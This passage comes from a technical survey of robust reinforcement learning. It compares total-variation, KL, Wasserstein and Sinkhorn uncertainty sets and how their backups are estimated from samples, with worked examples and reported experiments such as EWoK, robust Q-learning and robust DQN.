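and the ranking of actions doesn't change. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, an error of 1 in the constant moves all values by 0.98. Setting the infimum to 0 thus gives the right policy for an unconfined adversary even when no fail state exists, although the values themselves are wrong.

This argument has two limits. First, if a fall ends the episode, the value after the fall stays at 0 while all other values shift, so a constant that is too high makes survival look better than it is. Second, the dual function must be able to reach the right threshold. On a task such as Pendulum, where all values are negative, the best thresholds are negative too. Panaganti and colleagues restrict the dual function to non-negative values in their analysis, so the best threshold available on such a task is 0, the target becomes $r+\gamma V(s')$, and the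 backup is no longer robust.

Lu and colleagues replace the fail state with the weaker assumption that the lowest optimal robust value over all states is zero, which they call vanishing minimal value. They illustrate the difference with a two-step problem. One state gives no reward and leads with probability $\rho$ to a state that gives reward 1. An adversary with radius $\rho$ can reduce that probability to zero, so the first state has robust value 0 even though the agent can leave it under the nominal model.

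### Taking the minimum over a batch

One alternative is to replace the infimum with the lowest value among the next states in the current training batch. The adversary can then choose from perhaps a thousand next states instead of one, because the batch includes states that followed other state-action pairs. The practical algorithm of Panaganti and colleagues instead keeps the constant at 0.

For a known value function, a batch minimum is never below the true infimum, so it biases the backup upward. It also varies from batch to batch. Suppose one record in 10,000 ends in a fall worth 0, and all other next states are worth at least 40. A batch of 1,000 records then contains a fall about 9.5 per cent of the time. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, every target in a batch with a fall is about 20 lower than in a batch whose minimum is 40. A dataset of a million records would almost certainly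 contain a fall, but its minimum could still miss any state that the data-collecting policy avoided.

Learned values add an error in the opposite direction. If a thousand next states have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1, the lowest estimate is about 3.2 too low on average. These errors compound because each round takes its minimum over values that the previous rounds have already shifted. A constant error of $\delta$ in every round's minimum eventually shifts all values by $\gamma\rho\delta/(1-\gamma)$. For the same $\gamma$ and $\rho$, that is $49.5\delta$, whereas the shift is only $0.98\delta$ if a fixed constant with the same error replaces the minimum. A known lower bound on the values is therefore safer than a minimum recomputed for each batch.

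### Confining the ball to the nominal support

The learner can instead change the target by defining the uncertainty set so that the adversary must stay on the nominal support. Then $m_{s,a}$ replaces the global infimum. Because $m_{s,a}$ differs between state-action pairs, errors in it do change the ranking of actions.

Estimating $m_{s,a}$ from one next state per pair is hard. Quantile regression can pool neighbouring pairs to fit a low quantile, such as the first percentile, but a hundred neighbouring records contain only about one value below it. If the worst outcomes are rarer than one in a hundred, the percentile also lies above the minimum, and the backup is too high by $\rho$ times the difference.

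Lu and colleagues study a confined set that needs no minimum at all. It contains every distribution that multiplies no nominal probability by more than $1/(1-\rho)$. Its worst case is the average of the lowest $1-\rho$ of next-state values, and the dual form is

$$\sup_\eta\Big\{\eta-\frac{1}{1-\rho}\,\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[(\eta-V(s'))_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The quantile regression used in robust fitted Q-iteration can estimate this from one next state per state-action pair. With $\rho=0.2$, the adversary in Example A can multiply probabilities by at most 1.25. It assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125 to the states worth 10, 5 and 2, so the worst-case expected value is 7.125.

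When the lowest value is zero, the ordinary total-variation worst case is $1-\rho$ times this number. Lu and colleagues use this identity to show that the problem with a total-variation adversary and a fail state is equivalent to the problem with the ratio-limited adversary and an additional discount factor of $1-\rho$ per step. The fail state therefore only adds discounting, and all the sensitivity to risk comes from reweighting next states that the nominal model can produce.

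### Rare outcomes in a KL ball

A KL adversary never needs the global infimum, but it has a different problem with unseen states. Let the next state be worth 0 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, and let $\rho=0.1$. The adversary raises the probability of the bad outcome to the $q$ that solves

$$q\log\frac{q}{0.01}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{0.99}=0.1.$$

At $q=0.08$ the left side is $0.1664-0.0675=0.0989$, and the solution is $q \approx 0.0805$. The true worst case is therefore about 0.92, compared with a nominal expectation of 0.99.

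Ten draws miss the bad outcome with probability $0.99^{10}\approx0.904$. The empirical KL ball then contains only distributions on the value 1, so the estimate is exactly 1 at every radius. If one of the ten draws is bad, the sample overstates the probability of the bad outcome by a factor of ten, and the estimate falls to about 0.74. The average estimate over all samples is about 0.975, which achieves roughly a fifth of the intended reduction. This is the plug-in bias again, but here almost all of it comes from samples that lack the bad outcome. The learner needs about 300 draws to see the bad outcome with 95 per cent probability.

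Knowing that the lowest value is 0 would solve the problem for total variation. At the same radius of 0.1, the true total-variation worst case is 0.89, and a learner with this knowledge would estimate 0.90 from a sample with no bad outcomes. This knowledge doesn't help with KL, because the amount of probability that a KL adversary can move to the bad outcome depends on that outcome's original probability. The learner has to estimate that probability, and a sample of ten provides almost no information about it.

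Pooling helps if the danger is similar at neighbouring pairs. Among a thousand neighbouring records, about ten contain the bad outcome, and a regression with both dual variables can use them all. The estimate is still noisy because each of the ten gets about eight times the weight it would have in an ordinary average.

### Resampling simulated next states

With a simulator, a learner can let the adversary choose among several possible next states before the agent sees one. Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, call their version EWoK, for "estimating the worst kernel", where the kernel is the transition model. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

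1. The agent takes an action, and the simulator draws $N$ possible next states.
2. The algorithm picks one of them with probability proportional to $e^{-V(s')/\kappa}$, where $V$ is the current value estimate.
3. The agent moves to that state, and any ordinary reinforcement learning method trains on the resulting record.

The weights are those of the KL worst-case distribution, with $\kappa$ as the dual variable $\lambda$. Because $\kappa$ is the same for all pairs, the method fixes the penalty on distance rather than the radius. The published formula also subtracts the average of the $N$ values before taking the exponential, but this doesn't change the probabilities because the common factor cancels when they are normalised.

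Wang, Gadot and colleagues prove that alternating between computing a policy's value and reweighting the transitions shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ per round. The proof assumes exact reweighting of the nominal model, so it doesn't cover the error from using a finite number of draws $N$. With $N$ draws, the algorithm can select only next states that the simulator has drawn, so no next state becomes more than $N$ times as likely as under the nominal model. In the rare-event example, the penalty coefficient that matches a radius of 0.1 is about 0.46. Resampling with this coefficient raises the probability of the bad outcome from 1 per cent to about 4.8 per cent with ten draws and 5.5 per cent with fifteen, while the true adversary raises it to 8 per cent.

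A small grid experiment shows the same shortfall. The agent must walk past a cliff to reach a goal. Its moves succeed 90 per cent of the time, and a step along the edge ends in a fall 4 per cent of the time. With a KL radius of 0.4, the exact adversary can raise the chance of a fall to about 31 per cent. EWoK used $N=5$, and five draws include a fall only about 18 per cent of the time. The learned policy still closely resembled the optimal robust policy and stayed away from the edge, whereas the optimal policy for the nominal model walks along it.

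The larger experiments combined EWoK with four standard algorithms, two on CartPole and two on a simulated two-legged walker that has to stand, walk or run. The original simulators are deterministic, so Wang, Gadot and colleagues added random noise to make the $N$ draws differ. In CartPole they added it to the cart's position. For the walker they added it to the actions, because noise in the state could produce a physically invalid body position.

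On CartPole, the agents trained with $N=15$ scored higher than the non-robust agents when the noise, masses, pole length or gravity differed from their training values. They also outperformed domain randomisation, which trains an agent on many altered simulators. Domain randomisation had an advantage in this comparison because it used a separate agent for each parameter, trained on altered values of that parameter, while EWoK trained a single agent on the unaltered simulator.

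On the walker, with $N=10$, the method generally lost less reward than the baselines when the average action noise shifted from zero or the joint damping changed. In the running task, its reward was lower than the baseline's under the nominal dynamics and higher under altered ones. A smaller $\kappa$ generally helped on the altered walkers, though Wang, Gadot and colleagues warn that too small a value makes policies overly cautious. Very small $N$ helped little, and larger $N$ did not always improve results. The extra simulation added about an hour to training runs of five or six hours.

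The method needs repeated draws from the same state and action, so it cannot run on an offline dataset or a single trajectory. Wang, Gadot and colleagues suggest drawing from a learned model instead. The adversary could then choose only among states the model generates, and the model may miss real dangers or generate impossible states.

### When the worst model visits states that the data never show

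The problem is harder for an agent that collects its own data, because the worst-case model may lead to states that the agent never reaches under the nominal model, and the agent must know how to act there. Lu and colleagues use an example with two states and three steps to prove that this can make robust learning impossible.

The good state gives a reward of 1 and the bad state gives 0. The agent starts in the good state, and under the nominal model it always stays there. From the bad state, one action leads back to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a lower probability $q$. Two versions of the problem differ only in which action is better. A total-variation adversary moves the agent from the good state to the bad one with probability $\rho$, so the robust value depends on choosing the right action in a state that the agent never visits under the nominal model.

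When $p=0.9$, $q=0.3$ and $\rho=0.2$, the robust value at the start is 2.58 with the right action in the bad state and 2.46 with the wrong one. The data are identical in both versions, so any agent loses at least 0.06 per episode on average in one of them. More episodes do not reduce this loss, which totals at least 60 after 1,000 episodes. Lu and colleagues chain such examples over $H$ steps to show that, for every algorithm, regret after $K$ episodes can grow in proportion to $\rho HK$.

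A learner avoids this difficulty if it has a simulator that can sample next states directly from the bad state, or an offline dataset that covers that state. The difficulty leaves the agent without the information it needs to choose an action, whereas the missing infimum in the backup only shifts all values by a constant.

The obstacle remains even if every state has positive probability. Lu and colleagues note that the nominal model could lead from the good state to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$. With $H=30$, that probability is about one in a billion, so the agent would need on the order of a billion transitions to see the bad state once. They also report an essential flaw in a 2022 proof by Dong and colleagues, who claimed regret of order $\sqrt K$ for total-variation sets, assuming that the nominal model can reach every state.

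The vanishing-minimal-value assumption avoids the problem. Every state that the adversary might choose as its destination then has value zero whatever the agent does there, so there is nothing to learn about it. Under the equivalent ratio-limited set, the adversary can make a state more likely by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho)$ per step, and the additional discount multiplies the state's contribution by $1-\rho$ per step. The two factors cancel, so a state that the agent almost never visits under the nominal model also has almost no influence on the robust value.

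Under this assumption, Lu and colleagues give an algorithm for finite tables that estimates transition probabilities from counts, adds a bonus to the value of rarely tried actions, and follows the policy that looks best. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal robust value, it needs a number of samples of order

$$\min\{H,1/\rho\}\,\frac{H^2|S||A|}{\varepsilon^2},$$

up to logarithms. A larger radius makes learning easier here, because the adversary makes the distant future matter less.

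Ghosh and colleagues instead confine the adversary to the nominal support. For KL balls, this excludes states that can never appear in the data, but not states that almost never appear. At $\rho=0.1$, a KL adversary can raise the probability of the one-in-a-billion transition to about 0.7 per cent, roughly a seven-million-fold increase, and no additional discount offsets it. Guarantees for KL balls therefore need some control over rare outcomes as well as a shared support.

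### The case for confining the adversary

An unconfined adversary can also make a policy needlessly cautious. If a robot chooses an action 50 times a second, a total-variation adversary with $\rho=0.1$ can put it on the floor with probability 0.1 at every step, even when it is standing still. The robot then falls after ten steps on average, or a fifth of a second, and has a 0.5 per cent chance of staying upright for a second. No change in friction or mass could cause this, because a standing robot takes longer than a fiftieth of a second to reach the floor.

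A policy optimized against such falls gives little weight to later rewards. Lu and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the robust values of any two states differ by at most $1/\rho$, however long the task. With $\rho=0.1$ the limit is 10, even if the task has 1,000 steps and the states' values differ by several hundred under the nominal model.

Wang, Gadot and colleagues make a similar objection to contamination sets, in which the adversary can, with probability $R$, replace the next state with any state, however implausible. They call this too conservative in practice. Contamination sets are easier to estimate, though. Their worst case is $(1-R)\,\mathbb{E}^\circ[V]+R\inf V$, so a single sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate if the infimum is known.

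The walker experiments suggest a compromise in which the random variation comes from noise in the actions, so the adversary can choose only next states that the body could reach. By choosing the noise, the designer decides which disturbances to guard against, and the adversary decides how often they occur.

Restricting the adversary to observed next states is a weakness when the nominal model omits something that happens in reality. If the real floor has slightly more friction than a deterministic simulator's, the robot's foot lands a few millimetres from the simulated position. A KL ball of any radius excludes this next state. A total-variation ball includes it, but treats it as no more plausible than a sudden collapse, because neither measure depends on how far apart two states are. Wasserstein distance does depend on this, and an adversary in a Wasserstein ball can move probability from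 an observed next state to a nearby one that no sample contains.

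## Wasserstein backups: moving next states instead of reweighting them

A Wasserstein adversary can affect even a deterministic simulator, and the dual form of its backup needs only one next state per state-action pair. However, evaluating this form requires searching for the worst state near each observed next state.

### The dual form

Suppose the adversary moves each nominal next state $s'$ to a destination $y$, possibly splitting its probability among several. The Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge1$, raised to the power $p$, is the smallest average of $d(s',y)^p$ over all assignments whose destinations have distribution $P$, where $d$ is the distance between states. Order 1 gives the average displacement used so far.

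Choosing a distribution in the ball therefore amounts to choosing destinations that minimise $\mathbb{E}[V(y)]$ while keeping $\mathbb{E}[d(s',y)^p]$ at or below $\rho^p$. Attach a price $\lambda\ge0$ to this constraint. The adversary then minimises $\mathbb{E}[V(y)+\lambda d(s',y)^p]-\lambda\rho^p$, and it can pick the best destination for each next state separately:

$$\inf_{W_p(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[V]=\sup_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[V_\lambda(s')\big]-\lambda\rho^p\Big\},\qquad V_\lambda(s')=\inf_y\big\{V(y)+\lambda\,d(s',y)^p\big\}.$$

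No second variable $\eta$ is needed, because moving probability cannot change its total. The argument shows only that the right side is no larger than the left. *Lipschitz Regularity in Wasserstein Robust Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang and Blanchet, 2026) states the equality for continuous state spaces and credits it to Blanchet and Murthy. The equality requires $V$ to be non-negative, to have a finite nominal expectation and to take the lower value wherever it jumps.

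In Example D, states lie on a line, and the value is 10 below position 1 and 0 from position 1 onwards. The next state is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the uncertainty set has radius 0.04 in Wasserstein distance of order 1. Moving probability $p$ from 0.9 to 1 gives a distance of $0.1p$, so the radius allows $p$ to be at most 0.4, and the worst-case expected value is $10-0.4\times10=6$.

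In the dual, $V_\lambda(0.9)=\min(10,\,0.1\lambda)$ and $V_\lambda(0.5)=\min(10,\,0.5\lambda)$. At $\lambda=100$ both equal 10, so the objective is $10-100\times0.04=6$. The objective is 5.5 at $\lambda=50$ and 2 at $\lambda=200$. An adversary that can only reweight the two observed next states cannot bring the backup below 10, since both states have that value.

### One next state per pair

For a fixed $\lambda$ the dual objective is linear in the nominal distribution. As in robust fitted Q-iteration, the learner can therefore fit a function $\lambda(s,a)$ from one next state per pair, by minimising the average over records of

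$$\lambda(s,a)\,\rho^p-V_{\lambda(s,a)}(s').$$

The slope of this loss in $\lambda$ is $\rho^p-d(s',y)^p$, where $y$ is the state to which the adversary moves $s'$. A gradient step raises $\lambda$ when the adversary moves the next state further than $\rho$ and lowers it when the move is shorter. As with the other distances, a badly fitted $\lambda$ makes the target too low on average, provided $\lambda$ was not fitted to the same next state.

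If each record has its own $\lambda$, the target is too high. In Example D, the best $\lambda$ for the record at 0.9 is 100, which gives 6. The best for the record at 0.5 is 20, which gives $10-20\times0.04=9.2$. The average is 7.6 instead of the correct 6, because the adversary can no longer use the budget for 0.5 to move 0.9. This error disappears in a deterministic simulator, where each state-action pair has only one possible next state.

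### The search for the worst nearby state

When $V$ is a neural network, $V(y)+\lambda d(s',y)^p$ can have many local minima. Any $y$ that the search finds gives an upper bound on $V_\lambda(s')$, so an incomplete search makes the backup too optimistic.

A thorough search can err in the opposite direction and make the estimate too low. Ordinary fitted Q-iteration evaluates $V$ only at recorded next states, whereas this search evaluates it at states that may be far from any data and selects those where the network's estimate happens to be low. In Example D, suppose the network has a false dip to 5 at position 0.53. At $\lambda=100$ the adversary gets $5+3=8$ by moving there from 0.5, so $V_\lambda(0.5)$ falls from 10 to 8. The maximum over actions inside $V$ also favours overestimates, so the total error could have either sign.

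The penalty $\lambda d^p$ limits how far the search must go. If values range from 0 to $V_{\max}$, moving to a state with $\lambda d^p>V_{\max}$ can't be better than staying at the observed one. At $\lambda=100$ in Example D, the search only needs to cover states within 0.1 of the observed state.

### Finite candidate sets

The simplest search compares a fixed list of candidates. In a finite state space, the list can include every state, which makes the search exact. Neufeld and Sester use this exhaustive search in a version of Q-learning (*Robust Q-learning Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Uncertainty*). After each transition, the algorithm finds the $\lambda$ that maximises the dual objective for the current $Q$, searches all states for the worst destination, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the resulting target.

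Neufeld and Sester's algorithm computes $\lambda$ from the nominal model, so that model must be known. Because $\lambda$ does not depend on the sampled next state, the one-sample target is unbiased. Neufeld and Sester prove that the algorithm converges to the robust value if the process keeps returning to every state-action pair and the step sizes shrink at the standard rate.

In a continuous space, a grid of candidate next states leaves gaps. If the candidates are 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2, plus the observed states, the nearest candidate beyond the edge in Example D is 0.3 away from 0.9. The adversary can then move only 0.133 of the probability within its budget, and the estimate is 8.67. Including the observed states lets the adversary leave them where they are. Without 0.5 on the list, it would have to move that state to 0.6. The average displacement would then be at least 0.05, which exceeds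 the budget, so the dual objective would grow without limit as $\lambda$ rises.

In one dimension with the order-1 Wasserstein distance, if the slope of $V$ never exceeds $M$, restricting candidate next states to a grid with spacing $h$ overestimates the worst-case value by at most $Mh$. But the number of candidates grows exponentially with dimension, so 20 points per dimension gives 64 million candidates in six dimensions.

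Neufeld and Sester tested their method on a betting game. The state is the number of heads among ten coins, and the agent can bet that the next throw will have more heads, bet that it will have fewer, or sit out. It wins or loses 1 per bet, and a tie loses. They trained with fair coins and tested the policies over 100,000 rounds with biased ones:

| Probability of heads in the test | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
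|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 35,082 | 22,892 | −1,567 | −18,438 | −31,386 |
| Radius 0.5 | 9,920 | 13,323 | 16,491 | 4,554 | −24,728 |
| Radius 1 | 2,050 | 4,387 | 11,091 | 15,201 | −8,174 |
| Radius 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Wasserstein distance between ten fair coins and ten coins with heads probability $q$ is $10\,|0.5-q|$, so the ball of radius 1 covers probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6. Within that range the non-robust policy earned far more than the robust one, which did better only under distributions outside its ball. This is because the adversary can choose distributions much worse than biased coins. With radius 1 it can raise the chance of two or fewer heads from 5 to 53 per cent. Biased coins reach that chance only at a distance of about 2.5.

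They also used the inventory problem of Liu and colleagues, where a policy with Wasserstein radius 1 had lower costs than the KL policy at all but two settings of the altered demand. The comparison is rough, because the two radii measure different things and the stated discount factors differ (0.45 and 0.9).

In a third test, the agent predicted whether Apple's next daily return would be strongly positive, slightly positive, slightly negative or strongly negative. The robust policy was right 28.7 per cent of the time and the non-robust policy 23.4 per cent. These figures match 27 and 22 correct predictions out of 94, a difference that chance could easily produce.

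### Gradient steps on the next state

Gradient descent scales better with dimension than grid search. The learner starts at the observed state and moves $y$ downhill on $V(y)+\lambda d(s',y)^p$. This fails in Example D because $V$ is flat at both observed states, so the search never leaves them and the estimate stays at 10.

Gradient descent finds the true minimum when $V$ is smooth and $\lambda$ is large enough. With order 2 and Euclidean distance, the term $\lambda\|s'-y\|^2$ has curvature $2\lambda$, so the sum $V(y)+\lambda\|s'-y\|^2$ is convex if $V$ never curves downward more strongly than that. The best $\lambda$ is roughly inversely proportional to the radius wherever $V$ has a slope, so small radii make the search easier. A cliff in $V$ breaks the condition because the curvature at its upper edge can be arbitrarily strong. Starting from several random points near $s'$ helps, but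 the search can still miss a narrow drop, and any miss makes the target too high.

*Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* also mentions training a network in advance to compute $V_\lambda$ from $V$, but does not use this approximation in its theory.

### Penalties on the slope

A learner can avoid the search by subtracting a penalty based on how steep $V$ is. Suppose $|V(x)-V(y)|\le M\,d(x,y)$ for all states, so that $M$ is a Lipschitz constant of $V$. Moving probability by an average distance of $\rho$ then cannot lower the expectation by more than $M\rho$:

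$$\inf_{W_1(P,P^\circ)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[V]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}^\circ[V]-M\rho.$$

This bound also holds for higher-order Wasserstein distances, because their balls of the same radius are smaller. It is exact if $V$ is linear and the adversary has room to move next states in the steepest direction. Otherwise it is too pessimistic.

If $M$ is one number for the whole state space, the penalty lowers every target by the same $\gamma M\rho$, which does not change the ranking of actions in a task that never ends. To affect the policy, the penalty must use the local slope of $V$ or influence its shape during training.

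The local version follows from the dual with order 2. Replacing $V$ near $s'$ by its linear approximation gives $V_\lambda(s')\approx V(s')-\|\nabla V(s')\|^2/(4\lambda)$, and the best $\lambda$ then gives

$$\mathbb{E}^\circ[V]-\rho\sqrt{\mathbb{E}^\circ\big[\|\nabla V(s')\|^2\big]}.$$

This is exact if $V$ is linear and the next states have enough room to move. Otherwise it is an approximation, and the true worst case is lower than the estimate if $V$ curves downward and higher if $V$ flattens out towards a minimum.

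The square root also brings back the double-sampling problem. If the slope is 0 or 2 with equal probability, the penalty should be $1.41\rho$, but applying the formula to one record at a time gives an average of $\rho$. Learning $\lambda(s,a)$ and subtracting $\|\nabla V(s')\|^2/(4\lambda)+\lambda\rho^2$ avoids this because the expected value of that expression is linear in the nominal distribution for a fixed $\lambda$.

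A neural network cannot represent the jump in Example D exactly, so suppose the fitted value drops in a straight line from 10 at position 0.98 to 0 at position 1. The true worst case for order 1 is still 6. The steepest slope is 500, so the Lipschitz bound is $10-500\times0.04=-10$, which is below any possible value. The slope at both observed states is 0, so a gradient penalty subtracts nothing and gives 10.

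### Smoothing the search with the Sinkhorn distance

Lu, Sester and Zhang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Q-learning*, replace the hard minimum over $y$ with a soft one. They measure distance with the Sinkhorn distance, which adds an entropy term to the order-1 transport cost. The term has weight $\tau$ and measures how far the joint distribution of $s'$ and $y$ departs from drawing $y$ independently from a fixed distribution $\nu$. The dual keeps its form, but $V_\lambda$ becomes

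$$V_{\lambda,\tau}(s')=-\lambda\tau\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\Big[\exp\Big(-\frac{V(y)+\lambda\,d(s',y)}{\lambda\tau}\Big)\Big].$$

As with KL, this backup contains the logarithm of an expectation, but here that expectation is over $\nu$, which the designer chooses. The learner can therefore draw as many candidate next states as it likes without a simulator. The nominal expectation stays outside the logarithm, so one recorded next state per pair is enough. If the reward depends on the next state, the learner must also be able to compute the reward at every candidate.

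A soft minimum is never below the hard one, so smoothing makes the backup too high compared with a Wasserstein ball of the same radius. Using finitely many random candidates inside the logarithm raises the backup further on average. As $\tau$ shrinks, the smoothed backup approaches the Wasserstein one, provided $\nu$ can produce every state.

Part of the radius goes to the entropy term before the adversary has moved anything harmful. Below a certain radius the ball contains no distribution at all, not even the nominal one. For Example D with $\nu$ uniform between 0 and 2:

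| Smoothing $\tau$ | Smallest usable radius | Worst case at radius 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 6.7 |
| 0.005 | 0.026 | 8.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.046 | none, the ball is empty |

The adversary's distribution also depends on the choice of $\nu$. Lu, Sester and Zhang demonstrated this with a $\nu$ that rarely produces large values in a problem where large values are the dangerous ones. The adversary's distribution put little probability on large values, even at small $\tau$. Their algorithm for financial problems therefore adds candidates close to the observed next state and, when extreme outcomes matter, candidates in the tails of $\nu$.

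The algorithm, robust DQN, changes only the target in a standard deep Q-learning method (DQN). It solves for $\lambda$ separately at each record, which causes the upward bias seen in Example D. Lu, Sester and Zhang acknowledge this bias and measure it for an agent that trades the S&P 500 share index, using 8,192 simulated next returns from each of seven states. When the agent was fully invested, the bias cancelled at most 0.42 per cent of the intended reduction in value. When it bet fully against the index, the bias cancelled between 2.2 and 16.2 per cent.

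The figure is probably small largely because the reward is the logarithm of the portfolio's growth. For a fully invested agent, that reward is exactly linear in the index's log return, so nearly the same $\lambda$ is best for every next state. In Example D, where the best $\lambda$ differs between the two next states, the same shortcut cancels 40 per cent of the reduction. Fitting $\lambda(s,a)$ across records would remove most of this bias.

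Their first experiment is a game in which the agent bets on whether a random number between 0 and 1 will rise or fall. It estimates the number's distribution from only five samples, and losses count five times as much as gains. Over 100 repetitions, the average rewards per step were:

| Agent | Mean | Worst 5% cut-off | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 0.032 | −0.110 | 0.062 |
| Radius 0.05, $\tau=0.0001$ | 0.031 | −0.076 | 0.051 |
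| Radius 0.1, $\tau=0.0001$ | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.049 |
| Radius 0.1, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.041 | −0.034 | 0.055 |
| Radius 0.2, $\tau=0.0001$ | 0.027 | 0.004 | 0.025 |

When gains and losses counted equally, the robust agent did worse than DQN, with a mean of 0.091 against 0.101. Lu, Sester and Zhang attribute the weaker protection at $\tau=0.01$ to a mismatch between $\nu$ and the true distribution. Another possible explanation is that the entropy term uses up about 0.039 of the radius of 0.1 at that setting, leaving about 0.061. The cut-off is consistent with this, since it falls between those for radii 0.05 and 0.1.

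In the share-index experiment, agents were trained on a simulator fitted to historical data and tested on actual prices from 2021 to 2025. The Sharpe ratio, which divides excess return by volatility, was 0.37 for DQN and 0.52 for the best robust agent. Four of the five robust settings had a higher Sharpe ratio than DQN, and all five had smaller maximum losses. Holding a smaller position throughout would reduce losses but leave the Sharpe ratio about the same, so smaller positions alone don't explain the robust agents' higher ratios. However, the index itself had a Sharpe ratio of 0.59 and earned more than any agent, and the test covers a single five-year period.

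### Moving the noise instead of the state

So far the adversary has moved the next state directly. If the dynamics have a known form $s'=f(s,a,w)$, where $w$ is random noise, the adversary can instead move the noise within a Wasserstein ball. The dual is the same, except that it searches over $w$ and evaluates $V(f(s,a,w))$.

An adversary that perturbs the noise can reach only states that the dynamics allow, and how far it can move the next state depends on the action. Suppose a robot's position changes by $aw$, where $a$ is the commanded step and $w$ is a motor efficiency close to 1. Changing $w$ by 0.1 shifts a half-metre step by 5 centimetres but has no effect on a robot that stands still. An adversary that moves the state directly can also push the standing robot. Perturbing the noise is therefore a suitable model of a worn motor, but it misses forces that the equation for $f$ leaves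 out, which moving the state directly can cover.

Knowing the dynamics can also solve the sampling problem. If the noise $w$ has the same distribution at every state-action pair and the learner can recover its value from each recorded transition, then a thousand transitions give a thousand values of $w$. For any pair $(s,a)$, each value gives a possible next state $f(s,a,w)$, which amounts to simulator access.

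Wang and Blanchet distinguish between a noise adversary that sees the agent's current action and one that does not. Against the second, the best policy usually has to randomise, as it does against the adversary with one budget per state.

Both Q-learning methods above let the adversary change only the uncertain part of the state. The trading state has 62 components, of which 60 are past daily returns. A ball on the whole state would let the adversary change those past returns, so Lu, Sester and Zhang put the ball on the next return alone and compute the other components from it. This also reduces the search from 62 dimensions to one. In their stock example, Neufeld and Sester prevent changes to past returns by setting the cost of such changes to infinity.

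### Smoother values

An ordinary value function can be infinitely steep even when the rewards and transitions are well behaved. Wang and Blanchet give an example on the interval from 0 to 1 where the state doubles at each step until it reaches 1. For $\gamma\approx0.707$ and a suitable reward with bounded slope, the value is $\sqrt{s}$, whose slope is infinite at 0. Each step doubles small differences between states, and the discounting is too weak to offset this.

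A KL ball changes nothing in this deterministic example. Wang and Blanchet prove that a Wasserstein ball of any positive radius gives the robust value a finite slope on bounded regions, provided rewards and nominal transitions change at a bounded rate with the state. For order 1 and non-negative bounded values, the argument has three steps:

1. If two states are a distance $t$ apart, their nominal next-state distributions are at most $L_Pt$ apart for some constant $L_P$. The ball of radius $\rho$ around one therefore lies inside the ball of radius $\rho+L_Pt$ around the other.
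2. The best price never exceeds $V_{\max}/\rho$, because the dual objective would otherwise be negative. Enlarging the radius by $L_Pt$ therefore lowers the worst case by at most $V_{\max}L_Pt/\rho$.
3. The slope of the robust value is then at most the slope of the reward plus $V_{\max}L_P/\rho$.

In the doubling example with $\rho=0.04$, this limits the slope to about 51. The bound grows as $1/\rho$, so a small radius guarantees little smoothness, but a finite slope makes grids and function approximation easier to justify. For a noise adversary, the proof needs an extra condition. It is sufficient that a small change in the noise can always offset a small change in the starting state. The robot above violates this sufficient condition when it stands still, because $w$ then has no effect on where it ends up.

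### Policy gradients

Policy-gradient methods adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that increases its value. With an adversary, changing the policy also changes the worst-case transitions. *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* avoids differentiating these transitions because, when the worst case is unique, a small change in the policy has the same first-order effect as if the transitions stayed fixed. The gradient combines the usual term for the current action with the derivative of later values, averaged over the worst-case next states.

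When several transition distributions tie for worst, the worst-case value can have a kink. Suppose two of them tie, and raising a policy parameter increases the value under one at rate 1 and decreases it under the other at rate 2. The worst-case value then falls at rate 2 if the parameter is raised and at rate 1 if it is lowered, so the current setting is a peak. The average of the two gradients is $-0.5$, and following it would move the parameter away from that peak.

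The uniqueness condition in the dual formula can fail even when the worst-case distribution is unique. In Example D at $\lambda=100$, staying at 0.9 and moving to the edge both give 10, so the destination is not unique. For finite state and action spaces, *Policy Gradient Learning for Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes under Wasserstein Ambiguity* therefore treats the robust value as the minimum of finitely many smooth functions and takes steps that account for all the active ones. It proves that these steps never lower the robust value. In its finite-state experiments, the policies came close to the exact robust ones, and keeping the derivatives of later values was important for accuracy.

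### What counts as a small change

The distance $d$ determines which errors the agent guards against. Measuring a position in millimetres instead of metres makes the same physical displacement a thousand times as large under $d$. A state that mixes positions, angles and velocities therefore needs a weight for each, and these weights should reflect how far each component of the real system may stray from the nominal one. The infinite cost on past returns is an extreme case of such a weight.

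The order $p$ determines whether the adversary can concentrate its budget on a rare disaster. In Example D, with a radius of 0.04, the worst case is 6 for order 1 but 8.4 for order 2. For order 2, the budget is $0.04^2=0.0016$, and moving the next state from 0.9 to the edge uses $0.1^2=0.01$ per unit of probability. In the limit of very large orders, no next state may move further than 0.04, and the worst case is 10.

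The order matters for the robot that makes 50 decisions a second. Suppose the fallen position is 1 metre away from standing and the radius is 1 centimetre. With order 1, the adversary can move 1 per cent of the probability to the floor at every step, so the robot falls after 2 seconds on average. With order 2, it can move only 0.01 per cent, so the robot falls after 200 seconds on average. An order-1 adversary can therefore be almost as unrealistic as a total-variation one. If different friction shifts every next state by at most 5 millimetres, a radius of 5 millimetres covers the change at any order, and a higher order makes the backup less cautious about sudden falls.

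Straight-line distance also ignores obstacles. Two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall may be a centimetre apart, so even a small Wasserstein radius lets the adversary move the robot through the wall. Measuring distance along paths the robot could take, or moving the noise instead of the state, prevents this.

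## How errors in the backup become a gap in the robust value

A learner applies the estimated backup many times, so an error in one round enters the targets of the next. An error that is small in a single backup can therefore become large by the time the values converge.

### From one backup to the fixed point

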